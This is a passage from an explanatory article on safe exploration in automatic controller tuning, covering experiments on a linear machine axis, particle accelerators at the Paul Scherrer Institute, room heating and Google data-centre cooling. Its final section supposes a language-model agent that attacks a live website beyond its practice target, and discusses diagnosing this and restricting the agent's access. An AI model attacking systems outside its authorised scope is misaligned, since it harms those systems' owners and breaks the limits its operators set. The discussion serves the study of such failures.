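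A second experiment used 300 movements of random length. The researchers then compared the algorithm's final settings with the machine's own automatic tuning and with settings interpolated between the best ones from a grid of recorded tests. The algorithm's settings and the automatic ones stayed within the vibration limit, but the interpolated ones often exceeded it. On a six-millimetre movement, the interpolated settings made the machine unstable and triggered its emergency stop. This happened even though the settings for the nearest movements in the grid, five and ten millimetres, were safe and the researchers had prepared the grid for exactly the load in use.

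The clean result for the algorithm covers the settings it ended up with, not every movement it made while exploring.

The algorithm also allows some violations when conditions change unexpectedly. Once it has added 30 data points, it stops exploring and uses the best settings found so far. It starts exploring again when the context is new or when the machine exceeds the limit. The context would not show a worn bearing, so a violation might be the first sign of it. This may be a reasonable tradeoff for a machine that can vibrate too much once and keep working, although König and colleagues write that a single movement with excessive vibration is unacceptable in continuous operation.

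They also simulated a steady drift in the machine's position reading. A version of the algorithm that received the size of the drift as part of its context kept performance near the best possible, while a version without this information performed poorly. This fits the theory about contexts, but the approach requires measuring the drift first.

### Settings that arrive too late

The machine took about 2.4 seconds per movement, and the original algorithm's computing time grew with each data point. If conditions change faster than the computer can calculate, the settings are out of date before the machine uses them. König and colleagues simplified the algorithm to keep its computing time roughly constant, and tried two ways of doing calculations in advance.

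One method calculates settings for the next several movements in advance. It learned faster, but it has to know what those movements will be. If the plan changes, the machine may receive settings for the wrong load, which the researchers acknowledge could be unsafe. The other method fills a table with settings for every combination of load and movement length. It can handle unexpected changes, but in the test, updating the table took 75 seconds, about as long as 30 of the earlier movements, and no new data could be added until the update finished.

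In both versions, the machine falls back on preset gains while the computer is still calculating and whenever the safe set for the current load is empty. Those gains have to be safe for every load and every length of movement.

### Hundreds of limits at once

In most trials, researchers monitor one or two safety measures. *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2022) reports tuning up to 16 parameters under 224 constraints on two machines at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. One accelerates protons and the other produces very short X-ray pulses. Both need frequent tuning, partly because their errors change over time. If too many particles leave the beam, they can damage equipment. On the proton machine, exceeding the limit at a single loss monitor triggers a safety system that stops the beam, and restarting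 takes time.

That safety system is the fallback, and it makes experiments possible that would otherwise be reckless. But the aim is to avoid triggering it.

Noise matters much more here than it did for the drones because there are so many limits to exceed. If each of 224 losses independently has a 0.1% chance of exceeding its limit during a test, there is about a 20% chance that at least one will. With bell-shaped noise, a single constraint needs a margin of about 1.6 standard deviations to keep the risk to 5%. If all 224 were close to their limits, each would need about 3.5 to keep the overall risk at that level. This is a worst case, since most of them are probably nowhere near their limits.

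Kirschner and colleagues average several readings at each setting to give the model a better estimate of the usual loss. They also require an extra safety margin, because the model predicts only the average loss and a brief spike can still trip the monitor.

Their algorithm also limits the size of each change. In the main version, each test must stay close to the best setting found so far, at a distance of no more than a tenth of the normalised range. The automatic systems that keep the beam stable may not be able to follow a sudden jump, so a jump between two safe settings can be unsafe. The safe sets of SafeOpt and TVSafeOpt cannot represent this, because whether they include a setting does not depend on the setting before it. The pauses between the Crazyflie's flights dealt with a related problem.

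Human judgement also affects the model, because operators see plots during tuning of which settings the algorithm classifies as safe, and can change the length scale if the plots look wrong. In an artificial example from Kirschner and colleagues, the length scale is too long, so the model classifies too wide a region as safe after a single reading and the algorithm soon tests an unsafe setting. With a shorter length scale, the algorithm expands the region in smaller steps. An experienced operator may well notice such an error, but a safe run is then partly due to the operator.

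### One trial a day

Heating a room ought to be a good test of safe exploration in a changing environment, because the weather changes on its own and mistakes do little harm. In *Safe Contextual Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Room Temperature PID Control Tuning*, Fiducioso, Curi and colleagues (2019) designed a method that measures the outside temperature each morning, chooses the controller's gains for the day and scores the result in the evening. They compared it with the robust settings that Siemens was using in buildings and with optimisers that ignored safety.

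This comparison simulated the heating season, using disturbances from real data. In a real building, one trial a day for a six-month season would give about 180 trials. Even if all of them ran without a failure, they would show only that the daily failure rate was below about 1.7%, and each competing method would need another winter, with different weather. A simulation can test every method in the same weather, but it leaves out problems that nobody thought to include, such as an open window or a stuck valve.

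### Who made the starting point safe

Each of these machines began with settings that already worked. Researchers chose the AR.Drone's initial gains, the manufacturer supplied the Crazyflie's, and Widmer and colleagues roughly tuned the walking robot's by hand. For ETSO and the linear axis, the fallback also had to remain safe after every change. The trials therefore show that an algorithm can improve on a safe controller without doing much harm, but not that an agent can find one by itself. They offer little help to an operator who doesn't have a safe controller to start from.

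It is also hard to know how typical the published results are. Stenger and colleagues observe that researchers often test these methods on individual case studies, which makes it difficult to tell whether a method works in general or depended on favourable design choices. A laboratory that adjusts its kernel until the robot stops falling will probably publish only the last run. Nobody has counted the unpublished failures, so a failure rate can't be calculated from the published successes.

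Of the 110 studies in the review, 26 used laboratory demonstrators such as pendulums and small drones, and 57 used Bayesian optimisation without extensions. Most tuned fewer than ten parameters. According to the review, methods in the literature are more advanced than those people use outside the laboratory.

### Cooling buildings full of computers

Learned controllers run some large cooling systems. Cooling is a relatively safe first use for them because temperatures usually take minutes to change, which gives an operator time to step in.

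*Data Center Cooling Using Model-Predictive Control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment on a server floor at Google. The controller started with little knowledge of how fans and water valves affected the temperature. For the first few hours it used a simple form of safe exploration, varying the fan and valve settings at random but only in small steps and within a range considered safe in advance. It used the resulting data to build a model and then controlled the floor more efficiently than the existing system.

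*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, published the same year by the AI company DeepMind, described a system that directly controlled cooling in several of Google's data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how possible actions would affect energy use. The system discarded actions whose predicted effects were too uncertain and those that broke its safety constraints. The data centre's own control system then checked the chosen action before carrying it out. Operators could take back control at any time, and ordinary control rules took over if the system failed. DeepMind also kept the system within a narrower operating range than necessary, accepting smaller savings.

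Savings grew from about 12% to about 30% over nine months as the system collected data. One operator noticed that it had learned to use cold winter weather to produce colder water than usual. But these figures compare each site with its own past, and the weather and computing load also change over nine months. There was no matching data centre without the system for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from those changes. Energy savings are also weak evidence of safety. Assessing safety would require a record of how often temperatures went out of range and how often operators or backup rules had to intervene.

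In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) applied the approach at two commercial sites run with the equipment maker Trane. They reported savings of about 9% and 13%, and named satisfying the constraints and evaluating the controller among the main difficulties. The good record of such systems owes a lot to safeguards outside the learning, such as narrow limits, a second check and a conventional controller that can take over, and not only to the agent's estimate of its own uncertainty.

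### Language-model agents on live systems

A language-model agent chooses actions such as running code or filling in web forms. Its possible actions are far harder to list than the positions of a valve, so nobody can set the same kind of limits on them.

Suppose such an agent is testing the security of a practice copy of a website, finds a link to the real site and attacks that too. It may have mistaken the real site for part of the exercise. If so, the cause is epistemic uncertainty, and telling the agent which site is real should stop the attacks. An operator could check this by replaying the situation many times, with and without that information.

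If the agent attacked just as often either way, ignorance about the setting would not explain its behavior, unless it disbelieved what it was told. Better information wouldn't help, and the operator would have to restrict what the agent can reach, for example by cutting off its internet access. That limit is much cruder than a safe range for a valve because it also rules out many harmless actions.
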